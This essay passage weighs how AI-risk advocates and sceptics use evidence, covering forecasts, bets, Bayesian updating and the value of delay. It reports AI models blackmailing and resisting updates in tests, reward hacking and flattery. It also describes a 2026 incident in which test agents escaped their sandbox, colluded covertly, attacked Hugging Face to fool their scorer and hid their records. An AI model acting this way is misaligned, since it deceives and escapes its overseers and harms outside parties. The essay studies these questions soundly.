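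The absence of AI plots to kill everyone is a weak test, because optimists and pessimists should both expect to see none yet. A critic of the Mechanize essay who signs as S.K. points out that no known AI could take over or survive without people, so an attempt would gain it nothing.

### Predicting the end but not the path

Yudkowsky also responds more generally to the demand for early predictions, arguing that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps before them. This is sometimes true. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can predict the minute in which it will decay, but the chance that it will still be intact after an hour is about one in a billion billion.

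A theory can even predict that there will be no early warning. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down, and acts on its real goals once nobody can stop it. Some real dangers might work like that, so the idea shouldn't be rejected just because it is inconvenient to test. One reader replying to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly argued that the case for AI risk is often logical rather than empirical, because there are good reasons to think the dangerous behaviour won't appear, or will be trivially easy to counter, until systems are very capable. He said that if he can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, that is enough reason to worry that a future AI will think of it too.

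An advocate whose theory predicts nothing unusual before superintelligence arrives may have reason to worry, but not to be nearly certain of disaster. We trust the prediction that a radioactive atom will eventually decay because physicists have watched enormous numbers of other atoms decay at the same rate. A person facing a strong chess engine can be sure of losing because such engines have beaten so many people before. The advocate has no comparable evidence. Her conclusion may follow from her premises, but one of them, that training will produce lethal goals, is a claim about the world that logic alone can't establish.

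Theories that predict endpoints well usually also predict something about the path. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes will find it next month. Someone who thinks an epidemic will infect millions within five months should have a rough idea of how many it will have infected after two. The astronomer doesn't have to know the asteroid's colour, and it would be just as unfair to demand that Yudkowsky name the year in which superintelligence will arrive or describe its design. But a theory about how training shapes motives should have implications for the motives of AI systems that people are training now.

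It is therefore reasonable to demand intermediate predictions before being highly confident in the danger, but not before taking it seriously. An advocate who says that her theory predicts little early evidence also can't claim much support from whatever early evidence appears. On Bostrom's account, a weak AI with bad goals should look harmless, so an AI that schemes clumsily in a safety test either doesn't fit the account or isn't yet good enough at looking harmless. Someone who counts both the scheming and the lack of it as signs of danger breaks the rule about expected evidence.

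The book's supplement sometimes comes close to this. One page, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, discusses a finding that critics might consider encouraging. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that language models slip easily from one persona to another, and that even if an AI had a concept of goodness worth pursuing, nobody would know how to make it reliably pursue that concept. They may well be right. But if they don't count a result that suggests good behaviours occur together as good news, readers will want to know what result they would count.

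### "It will be fine" is also a prediction

Andreessen's own position is just as vulnerable to his questions. He wrote that AI has no goals and "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will", and he didn't say what would change his mind. If he means that AI has no feelings, no experiment on its behaviour will settle the question, but the claim gives us no reason to feel safe, because a chess engine has no feelings and still beats people. If he means that AI systems won't pursue ends that nobody assigned to them, the claim is testable, and the events of 2026 bear on it.

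Barnett and colleagues argue more carefully that the comparison between training and evolution fails because evolution can act only on the genome, which holds very little of what a brain learns, whereas AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training is closer to how a person learns. Someone raised in a culture where everybody considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too. "You do get what you train for," they conclude. S.K. doubts that people are so predictable and points out that they often break their culture's rules about sex outside marriage.

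This theory is easier to test than Andreessen's, but it doesn't make clear whether training produces the behaviour a developer rewards or the behaviour he wants. A developer who wants an AI to write working programs might reward it whenever a program passes a set of checks, and the AI might learn to fake the checks. Researchers call this reward hacking. A defender of the theory could count it as a success, because the AI's behaviour followed from its rewards, while a pessimist could count it as the gap between intention and result that she had warned about. Until the optimists say which behaviour they mean, their theory is about as hard to refute as the one they criticise.

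Some of their other claims can be checked against later events. In November 2025 they wrote that harmful behaviour by AI was rare, that language models had become dramatically more controllable with each version, and that the most plausible future risks had direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking.

### Alien drives or human ones

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists six cases that, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts:

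- An early version of Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic, schemed and attempted blackmail in tests.
- In an invented scenario, nine out of ten models from various companies chose, or at least acted out choosing, to kill a person rather than accept an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tasks, and one user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again.
- Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic tirades and called itself "MechaHitler".
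- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Several chatbots fed users' delusions, in some cases to the point of psychosis or suicide.

Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is distinctly human, since Hitler was a real person and people often cheat, flatter and blackmail one another. They think the list fits a theory of "human drives" better and so supports the opposite conclusion.

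Yudkowsky and Soares compare the alien theory with the view that it is easy to make AIs nice, while Barnett and colleagues compare it with the view that AIs have roughly human motives. Suppose someone starts with equal credence in all three views and then assigns these invented likelihoods to a set of cases like the six.

| View | Credence before | Chance of seeing such cases | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
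| AIs have alien drives | 33% | 80% | 50% |
| AIs have human-like drives | 33% | 70% | 44% |
| It is easy to make AIs nice | 33% | 10% | 6% |

With these numbers, the cases are strong evidence against the view that niceness is easy, but they barely help us decide whether the drives are alien. Yudkowsky and Soares would be right about the comparison they made, and Barnett and colleagues would be right that the list doesn't show anything alien.

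There is better evidence of strangeness. S.K. mentions that one version of ChatGPT became obsessed with spirals. Claude models seemed to share this interest, and nobody has explained it well. The supplement describes a model that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box in order to protect them. This example is much closer to the theory, because the model was apparently pursuing a distorted version of a goal that people had wanted it to have. Some of the supplement's other examples suggest less strangeness. A chatbot that recalls a holiday with its ex-wife is presumably repeating the sort of thing people write. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, doubts the alien premise for a related reason. Developers begin by training a model on a vast amount of human writing, which plausibly gives it human-like concepts such as honesty and harmlessness.

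Even if the human theory were completely right, that wouldn't make AI safe. S.K. remarks that if AIs have human drives, aligning them could be as hard as it would have been to keep Germans from embracing Nazism. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum considered the question of alienness irrelevant, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be dangerous. Barnett and colleagues argue more plausibly that superintelligent AIs would be acceptable if they were *morally* similar to humans and superintelligent humans were acceptable. But moral similarity requires more than human drives, and six cases of blackmail, cheating and hatred offer little reassurance that AIs have it.

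The six cases had all happened by the time the book came out in September 2025, so they do not count as its predictions either. Some of the pessimists deserve more credit for older writing. Bostrom argued in 2014 that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, which fits the blackmail and the killing in the invented scenario fairly well. I know of no comparable forecast that a chatbot would praise Hitler because of a badly worded instruction, and it would be generous to count that case as a success for any theory of drives.

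The supplement also warns that language models are "noisy sources of evidence" and that lessons from them may not carry over to superintelligence. This caution applies to the models' bad behaviour as well as their good behaviour, so it also weakens the six cases as evidence of what a superintelligence would want.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published its own account, covered in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), on the same day as an outside one. For the outside account, OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examine what the agents did and why. In *Brief independent investigation of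 agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents do not seem to have wanted power or revenge. Many had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, not to steal the answers. They inferred this from the agents' messages and written reasoning, which were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read them. They described those tools as often unreliable.

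What had each side said beforehand?

| Who | Said before July 2026 | How the incident bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | AIs pursue ends that only mostly coincide with helpfulness, and the difference appears in strange, high-pressure situations | It fits, since impossible tasks are such a situation, but it doesn't show that the ends were alien or would become lethal |
| Barnett and colleagues | Plausible risks have precedents such as reward hacking; harmful behaviour is rare; each version is more controllable | They had named the right kind of misbehaviour, but the claim about control looks much worse |
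| Andreessen | AI has no goals of its own and people control it | It counts heavily against the claim, unless "goals" means only conscious wishes |

Whether the incident contradicts the claim that harmful behaviour is rare depends on which agents you count. More than half of the agents that found the message board joined the attack, but the attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. Most of the others may never have found the board, in which case we don't know what they would have done. According to the LessWrong version of the report, at least one agent judged the plan malicious and decided not to take part.

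The attack and its motive can also support different explanations. Someone might think AI misbehaviour is equally likely to come from deep unintended drives that no patch will remove or from faults in training that developers can find and fix. If she thinks an attack like this was 30% likely given deep drives and 10% likely given fixable faults, learning of it raises her credence in deep drives from 50% to 75%. Then she reads that the agents were mainly concerned with their scores. If she thinks this motive was 60% likely given deep drives and 90% likely given fixable faults, her credence falls to 67%. The numbers are invented, and other people would choose different ones, but an honest reading of the incident has to count both the attack, which favours the pessimist, and the motive, which favours the optimist.

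Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, also published a list of what she had got wrong, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She says that before the investigation she expected a few separate escapes and a plan to steal answer keys. She didn't expect the scale, the amount of communication or the agents' efforts to disguise their own records. She was also surprised that agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and pressed one another to do the same "in a very human way".

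Simple reward hacking doesn't fully explain that last finding, because an agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't have sacrificed that score. Yudkowsky and Soares could accurately describe the loyalty as an unintended drive, and Barnett and colleagues could accurately describe it as a human one, but neither side had predicted it. If both now present it as confirmation of their views, they will be doing what the Mechanize essay accuses the pessimists of doing.

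More investigation could help distinguish between the explanations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants outsiders to be able to answer about such incidents, including whether developers can trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the planned remedies would address the causes. If the faults are fixable, changing the training that rewarded them should also reduce misbehaviour in situations the new training didn't cover. If they come from deeper drives, the particular behaviour should disappear while related behaviour appears elsewhere.

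There is already a little evidence of the first kind. S.K. cites Tim Hua's finding that, as of late August 2025, the model that induced psychosis least often was one whose developers had trained it on tasks with checkable answers rather than to please people. This suggests that at least some bad behaviour follows from particular choices in training. S.K. also quotes Yudkowsky as expecting that companies may well bring the problem under control with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". Yudkowsky deserves credit for making this prediction in advance, but it can't be tested unless he says where the weirdness will reappear, because otherwise a patch that works will look the same as one that only hides the problem.

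Cotra comes closest to answering Andreessen's question about the danger zone. She thinks that within six months of her August 2026 post, AI agents will probably be able to set up a lasting covert operation inside an AI company. She thinks they might then gradually take control of the company's systems and of later models. She also says that the July incident feels more than halfway from the reward hacks of early 2026 to a full AI takeover, but this claim is harder to test because nobody has a scale for measuring that distance.

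Her six-month forecast has a date and describes something investigators could look for. It is still hard to test, because it concerns what agents will be *able* to do, whether or not they do it, and because a successful covert operation would be difficult to find. Developers could test the ability directly by asking agents to attempt such an operation in a closed copy of a company's systems. If capable agents try hard and keep failing into the spring of 2027, her forecast was wrong.

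## Whether advocates change their minds

A forecast with a date, like Cotra's, is only useful if the person who made it revises her view when it fails. Outsiders can check whether an advocate says beforehand what would change her mind, and whether she has ever changed it, without first settling the argument about AI. The direction of the changes matters too. If someone revises often but only ever towards more danger, either the evidence has kept pointing that way or she interprets all evidence as a sign of danger.

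In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the magazine Asterisk, Collier accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of failing this test, though she too worries about superintelligence. Yudkowsky worked out his view mostly between 2005 and 2008, when he imagined that people would write AI by hand and doubted that neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of many connections) had much of a future. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, yet the book comes to the same conclusion. Collier calls its thesis "selectively permeable to evidence" because, she says, Yudkowsky and Soares use facts about present AI when those facts support their case and fall back on pure reasoning otherwise.

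Collier's best example is the book's account of where an AI's goals come from. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that engineers grow modern AI instead of crafting it, so they can't put good values in by hand and will get strange ones. But in 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that engineers would craft AI, and he still expected strange values, because he thought an AI's values would shift suddenly as it improved itself. Collier also objects to the book's use of Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up Kevin Roose's marriage. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Sydney as an AI that grew into something alien, but don't mention that developers have since made such open hostility very rare.

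Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the danger never depended on how people build AI. A powerful agent with the wrong goals is dangerous whether a programmer wrote the goals or training produced them, and it is not dishonest to reach the same conclusion through two different arguments.

But if grown and crafted AI are equally dangerous, the fact that modern AI is grown is no evidence for the thesis. If grown AI is more dangerous, the authors should have been less pessimistic before neural networks succeeded than after. Suppose that in 2006 someone thought a crafted superintelligence was 80% likely to be lethal and a grown one 95%, and put the chance that AI would be grown at 20%. Her overall estimate would have been 83%, and it would have risen to 95% as neural networks became dominant.

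Something like this may have happened to Yudkowsky. According to Garfinkel, he recalls a credence of roughly 50% in the early 2010s, far below the 99.5% he later gave Roose. Collier is right that the story stayed the same, but Yudkowsky's confidence in it seems to have grown a great deal. He should explain what he learned in between, and he can include the arrival of neural networks in that explanation only if he gives up the claim that architecture doesn't matter.

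Collier also argues that near-certainty of doom requires a fast take-off, an abrupt jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The book covers the idea in two sentences of its introduction. Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of her essay, told her that his arguments don't depend on it. That may be true of some of them, but his confidence probably does depend on it. If AI improves gradually, people can practise on weaker systems, and doom would require them to keep failing to learn from that practice. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein. AI has already spent years in that range, which should count at least a little against the view behind his prediction.

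### What Yudkowsky has revised, and a bet

Yudkowsky has changed his mind about major questions. He founded the organisation that became MIRI in 2000 to build superintelligence, but soon redirected it to warning people about the danger. He has also admitted that he was wrong to dismiss neural networks, and Collier gives him credit for this. But the first change happened more than twenty years ago and the second did not alter his conclusion, so neither answers her complaint about how he has treated evidence since 2008.

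A bet between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano is a better test, because both stated their probabilities in advance. The bet, described in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), was on whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at only 4%.

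Christiano also wrote down how an AI winning gold would change his views. He might raise his probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI that remakes the economy) by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a fast take-off from 30% to 50%. He said he would change his views somewhat less if the AI won without being able to solve the hardest problems. Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit, a factor of two, because he had given the event twice the probability Christiano had. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome a probability of 92%, only slightly more than Yudkowsky's 84%.

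In July 2025 AI systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet. But the systems didn't solve the hardest problem, and Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that in May a Google system had already solved a medium-hard problem from another elite contest, so anyone following closely should have done most of the revising of their views before the medal.

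Yudkowsky had also thought that a gold medal probably wouldn't happen, but he won because his forecast was less wrong. In the first version of his post, Christiano suggested that a reader who had trusted the two men equally might now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A commenter thought a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable because neither man had put much work into the question, and Christiano largely agreed. Christiano didn't include the chance that superintelligence would be lethal among the things he said the result would change.

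The two had trouble finding anything better to bet on. They looked for an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days". Yudkowsky named some events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ends, and $10 trillion being spent on training one AI. Christiano didn't expect spending on that scale before the danger arrived, but he was willing to bet on fast growth. This is an answer to critics who say that Yudkowsky names nothing that could count against him, though the events he named concern the path to superintelligence and not what it would do once it existed.

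### Changing the date without changing the danger

The AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", has revised its forecasts more openly than almost anyone else. Its December 2025 model, published on LessWrong, put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", reversed part of that delay. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt somewhat more confident. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the largest change in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

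| When | What the project expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | In its scenario, AI overtakes the best programmers in March 2027 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding about three years later than in the earlier model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again; Kokotajlo gives 50% to a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
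| November 2026 | All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down |

They count AI researchers as superhuman once a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. Their main reason for the November change was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The project calculated that AI was making progress go 1.7 times faster, which even the most aggressive version of its August model had given less than a 4% chance. They publicly asked why their model had been wrong, which is good conduct, but this large surprise came within three months of their saying they felt more confident.

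These revisions all concern when superintelligence might arrive. A person can move her forecast from 2027 to 2032 and back without changing her view of whether it would kill people. Journalists sometimes miss the difference. In January 2026, *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, an article on the Romanian site HotNews.ro, reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. He had said that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario, which is a claim about timing and not about whether they would end well.

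Christiano's views have moved in a similar way. In 2022 he gave transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040. By November 2026, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one in three chance that within a year, if nobody slows down, there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his estimate for a takeover itself. (Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.)

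80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) introduces lectures in which Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. In 2023, he put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future at about 50%. The newer figure may be a little more pessimistic, since it covers only takeover and people could also mess up the future in other ways, but it assumes a speed of development that the older one did not. The 80,000 Hours title makes this sound like a conversion, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds the picture, "except for the timing", remarkably close to what Christiano might have described in 2016.

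Some of Christiano's recent evidence concerns the danger itself. He says that present training methods produce AIs that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that AIs punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He also thinks the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles or aim for full control. If this evidence changed his estimate of the danger as well as his dates, it would help to know by how much.

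Another weakness of the November revisions is that some may have been predictable. By the rule about expected evidence, people shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next, because they should make any change they can foresee right away. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, wrote that he was shortening his timelines "again", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, suspects that many people were only "fixing their failure to update previously". He says the AI companies had been describing their acceleration for months, so a METR report that confirmed it shouldn't have been a shock. He also worries that some people are now overreacting, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

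### People who become less worried

Carlsmith's estimate rose from 5% to more than 10%, and Yudkowsky's seems to have roughly doubled. Prominent advocates who have become much less worried are harder to find. This is weaker evidence against the advocates than it looks, because someone who stops thinking the risk deserves major action is no longer an advocate, and usually has less reason to keep writing about it.

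One blogger announced that he was no longer an "AI doomer". He thought that large language models wouldn't turn into agents with goals of their own, and that AI with general intelligence would need a completely different kind of algorithm. In Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, he answers the hundreds of people who replied and gives up one of his reassurances, because he has come to doubt that the need to run slow physical experiments would keep a very fast-thinking AI on the same footing as humans. He wonders whether he is back to being a doomer "just with longer timelines", though he thinks some important differences remain.

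His case shows how easily a change of mind about AI timelines can be mistaken for a change of mind about AI risk. He also revised his views in both directions within two posts. But his main reason for worrying less is now weaker. He wrote when AI agents still struggled to order a burrito, and by July 2026 hundreds of them could coordinate an attack on Hugging Face. He might still say that the agents lacked goals of their own, but that would not make the attack less serious for the company.

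### Eight weeks of argument

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought people from both sides together for eight weeks and asked them to find out why they disagreed. The study was an adversarial collaboration, which opponents carry out jointly so that neither side can object to the design afterwards. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues summarise the full report, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk", in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

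The project had eleven "concerned" participants, all experts in relevant fields, and eleven "sceptics", nine of whom were superforecasters. Both groups forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
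|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement. The arguments did little to reduce it. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of those said this was because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

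The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

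The figure is an average over the possible answers, so a surprising answer could shift someone's estimate more. To illustrate how strong the better questions were, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a concerned person who starts at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. Her estimate falls to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. Critics have asked advocates to state conditions in this form. The equivalent sceptic starts at 1% and moves to 3.4% or 0.4%, depending on the answer, so even the more alarming answer leaves him far below the concerned person's initial 25%.

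The two groups also tended to want different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. A result that changed one group's views would often have little effect on the other's. This fits the finding by Koçak and colleagues that the two sides mostly agree about present facts and disagree about causes.

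Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a range of terrible outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Those outcomes included severe misery and the loss of half the population, so the groups agreed partly because the question was broader. Even so, sceptics who give a 30% chance can't think the whole idea is absurd.

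### Should equally informed people meet in the middle?

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally well informed and equally good at reasoning about a question. In a standard example, two friends split a restaurant bill equally in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Neither has any reason to trust her own arithmetic more, so both should become less confident. Conciliationists apply this reasoning to disagreements in general. Their opponents answer that someone who has reasoned correctly may stay confident, because otherwise she would have to doubt a sound argument whenever a clever person failed to follow it.

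Even a committed conciliationist would have trouble saying where the middle is. The plain average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. But if you average the odds by multiplying them and taking the square root, 1 to 4 and 1 to 832 become about 1 to 58, or 1.7%. On a logarithmic scale, the first method moves the sceptic almost all the way to 20% and the second moves both sides equally, but neither gives a figure close to 95%.

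To refuse to change your view at all, you need a reason independent of the dispute to trust yourself more than the other side. The concerned group could point to its expertise in AI, and the superforecasters to their records on other questions. Harms can point to MIRI's years of work on the problem. Collier, by contrast, says MIRI's institutional view is that the rest of the field is delusional because it doesn't want to admit that humanity is doomed. Anyone who reasons like this treats disagreement as proof that the other person isn't a peer, and so can never learn from disagreement.

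It also matters whether the people who agree with you reached their views independently. For both groups in the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of important news, not because they want to conform. That is sensible if the peers have found something out for themselves, but ten changes of mind contain little more information than one if they are all reactions to the same METR report.

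The forecaster Nuño Sempere has raised a related worry, that communities concerned about AI select for arguments that favour the risk. Suppose there are 20 good arguments on each side, and each should shift the odds by a factor of 1.5. People who are paid or inclined to look for dangers find 16 of the arguments for the risk, but hardly anyone looks for the arguments against it, so only four are found. A newcomer starts at 50% and weighs everything she reads fairly. The four arguments against the risk cancel four of those for it, and the remaining twelve take her above 99%. If she had seen all 40 arguments, she would still be at 50%. To correct for this, she has to ask how many arguments for the risk she would expect to find in such a community even if the risk were small.

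People are selected in much the same way, since those who find the arguments convincing are more likely to join the field. Collier thinks most people in AI safety probably chose to work in it because of Yudkowsky, directly or indirectly. Their agreement that the problem is serious is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. But people recruited this way should also lean towards his conclusions, and most of them still reject his near-certainty, so their disagreement is stronger evidence than disagreement from outsiders.

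Sempere's worry can't show that any particular argument is wrong. It also applies to the optimists, some of whom run or invest in AI companies, so financial interest as well as conviction can influence their search.

### Whether sceptics do any better

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration changed their minds no more readily than their opponents, but they said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, rather than theoretical arguments, would persuade them. The Hugging Face attack looks like at least a partial demonstration, so it would be worth asking the same eleven people for their estimates again.

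Some sceptics also protect their conclusions in the way Collier complains of. When readers told Deep Dish about language models that lie and cheat, the blogger answered that none of it was relevant, because general intelligence will be completely different. He said an AI that attempted blackmail in a test was play-acting at the researchers' request. This argument mirrors the pessimists' reply about architecture and has the same drawback. If today's models are not evidence about general intelligence, their good behaviour is not a reason for reassurance either.

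Ege Erdil, who helped write the Mechanize essay on unfalsifiable stories, has given more exact forecasts. He debated Kokotajlo in November 2026, and Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they agreed on far more than he had expected. Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. The result will favour Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to 1 if this happens and Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1 if it doesn't. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

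Those predictions are easy to check, but they are all about capabilities. The two men also disagreed about how future AIs will treat humans once the AIs vastly outnumber and outthink them, and about how reassuring it is that present AIs mostly seem nice. They could bet on that too, for instance on how often next year's agents will break out of a test when given an impossible task.

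## Acting on a fallible claim when the error may be irreversible

The loser of a bet about next year's AI agents can pay up and think again. Many advocates argue that a mistake about superintelligence might leave nobody to think again, so we should be careful even though they may be wrong. The argument has four steps:

1. People who want to build superintelligence soon may be mistaken about the danger, and so may people who want to wait.
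2. If we build it and it is lethal, nobody can undo the mistake.
3. If we wait and it would have been safe, we can still build it later.
4. So we should take serious precautions without first being certain of the danger.

Almost everyone would agree that both sides may be mistaken, and Mill was right that people have to act on fallible opinions anyway. The claims about what we can and can't undo are harder to defend.

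Advocates have warned about irreversible mistakes since at least 2002, when Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* that trial and error can't work for this kind of danger. People learned to cope with epidemics, car accidents and hostile tribes because these happened many times and left survivors. No one could learn from a disaster that ended humanity, so we would have to foresee it, act before anything had gone wrong, and accept the moral and economic sacrifices. Bostrom also argued that a danger that turns out to be unreal can still justify precautions. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom counts this as an existential risk at the time, even though we now know it couldn't have happened, because people can only base decisions on what they know when they make them.

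In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same idea to AI by dividing the future into "before" and "after". In the "before" period, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop engineers from changing its goals, so the engineers can test their ideas and fix their mistakes. In the "after" period, it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so every safeguard must already be in place and must work "on the first try".

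Bensinger illustrates the gap with a ruler who says his general can never stage a coup because the general receives only one new soldier a day. Bensinger argues that slow growth doesn't help, because tests on a general who is too weak to succeed don't reliably show what he will do when he is strong enough. Even if the ruler could read the general's mind, caught him wondering whether a coup would work yet, and somehow cured him of the thought, the cure would still have to last once a coup would work.

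This is a good reason not to trust the tests completely, but it doesn't show that a coup is likely. Most real generals who command enough soldiers to overthrow their governments never try. Bensinger needs his other arguments, about the strange goals that training produces, to show that an AI would be worse than the average general.

### What waiting buys

We can work out how much caution the argument supports with an invented example. Suppose that building superintelligence now gains 10 units if it is safe and loses 100 if it isn't, and that never building it counts as 0. If the risk is 20%, the expected value of building now is

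0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12

If safe superintelligence is worth +10 and a catastrophe −100, building it at a 5% risk of catastrophe has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or +4.5. The break-even point is a risk of about 9%. Someone who puts the risk at 20% thinks superintelligence would probably be safe, but should still refuse to build it now.

Now suppose we can wait, which loses us 2 units whatever we do afterwards. If waiting gives us a perfect test of whether the system is safe, we can build it if it passes and stop if it fails. At a 5% risk, this yields 0.95 × 10 − 2, or 7.5, which is more than building now yields. If we learn nothing while we wait, we face the same choice as before with 2 units less, which leaves 2.5. The table also includes a less reliable test, which catches 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones.

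| Choice | Risk of 5% | Risk of 20% | Risk of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +4.5 | −12 | −94.5 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then take the better option | +2.5 | −2 | −2 |
| Wait for the less reliable test | +5.6 | +1.2 | −2 |
| Wait for a perfect test | +7.5 | +6 | −1.5 |

In this example, delay is only worthwhile if we learn something from it. The test doesn't have to be perfect, but if the risk is 5%, a test that wrongly fails 10% of safe systems has to catch at least 59% of the dangerous ones. Otherwise, we would do better to build at once.

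Waiting for a perfect test is the best choice for anyone who puts the risk between 2% and 80%. Below 2%, the test's downsides outweigh the danger it removes. Above 80%, the AI is so unlikely to pass that testing isn't worthwhile, and the best choice is never to build it. So waiting to learn more is most useful to people who are truly unsure, and much less useful to near-certain pessimists.

This is awkward for anyone who says that early AI systems teach us little about superintelligence. Collier says that Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that we get only one shot assumes present systems are too different from superintelligence for us to learn anything from studying them. Bensinger disputes that reading, but if Collier is right, the result of studying present systems for several years would be close to the row of the table where we learn nothing.

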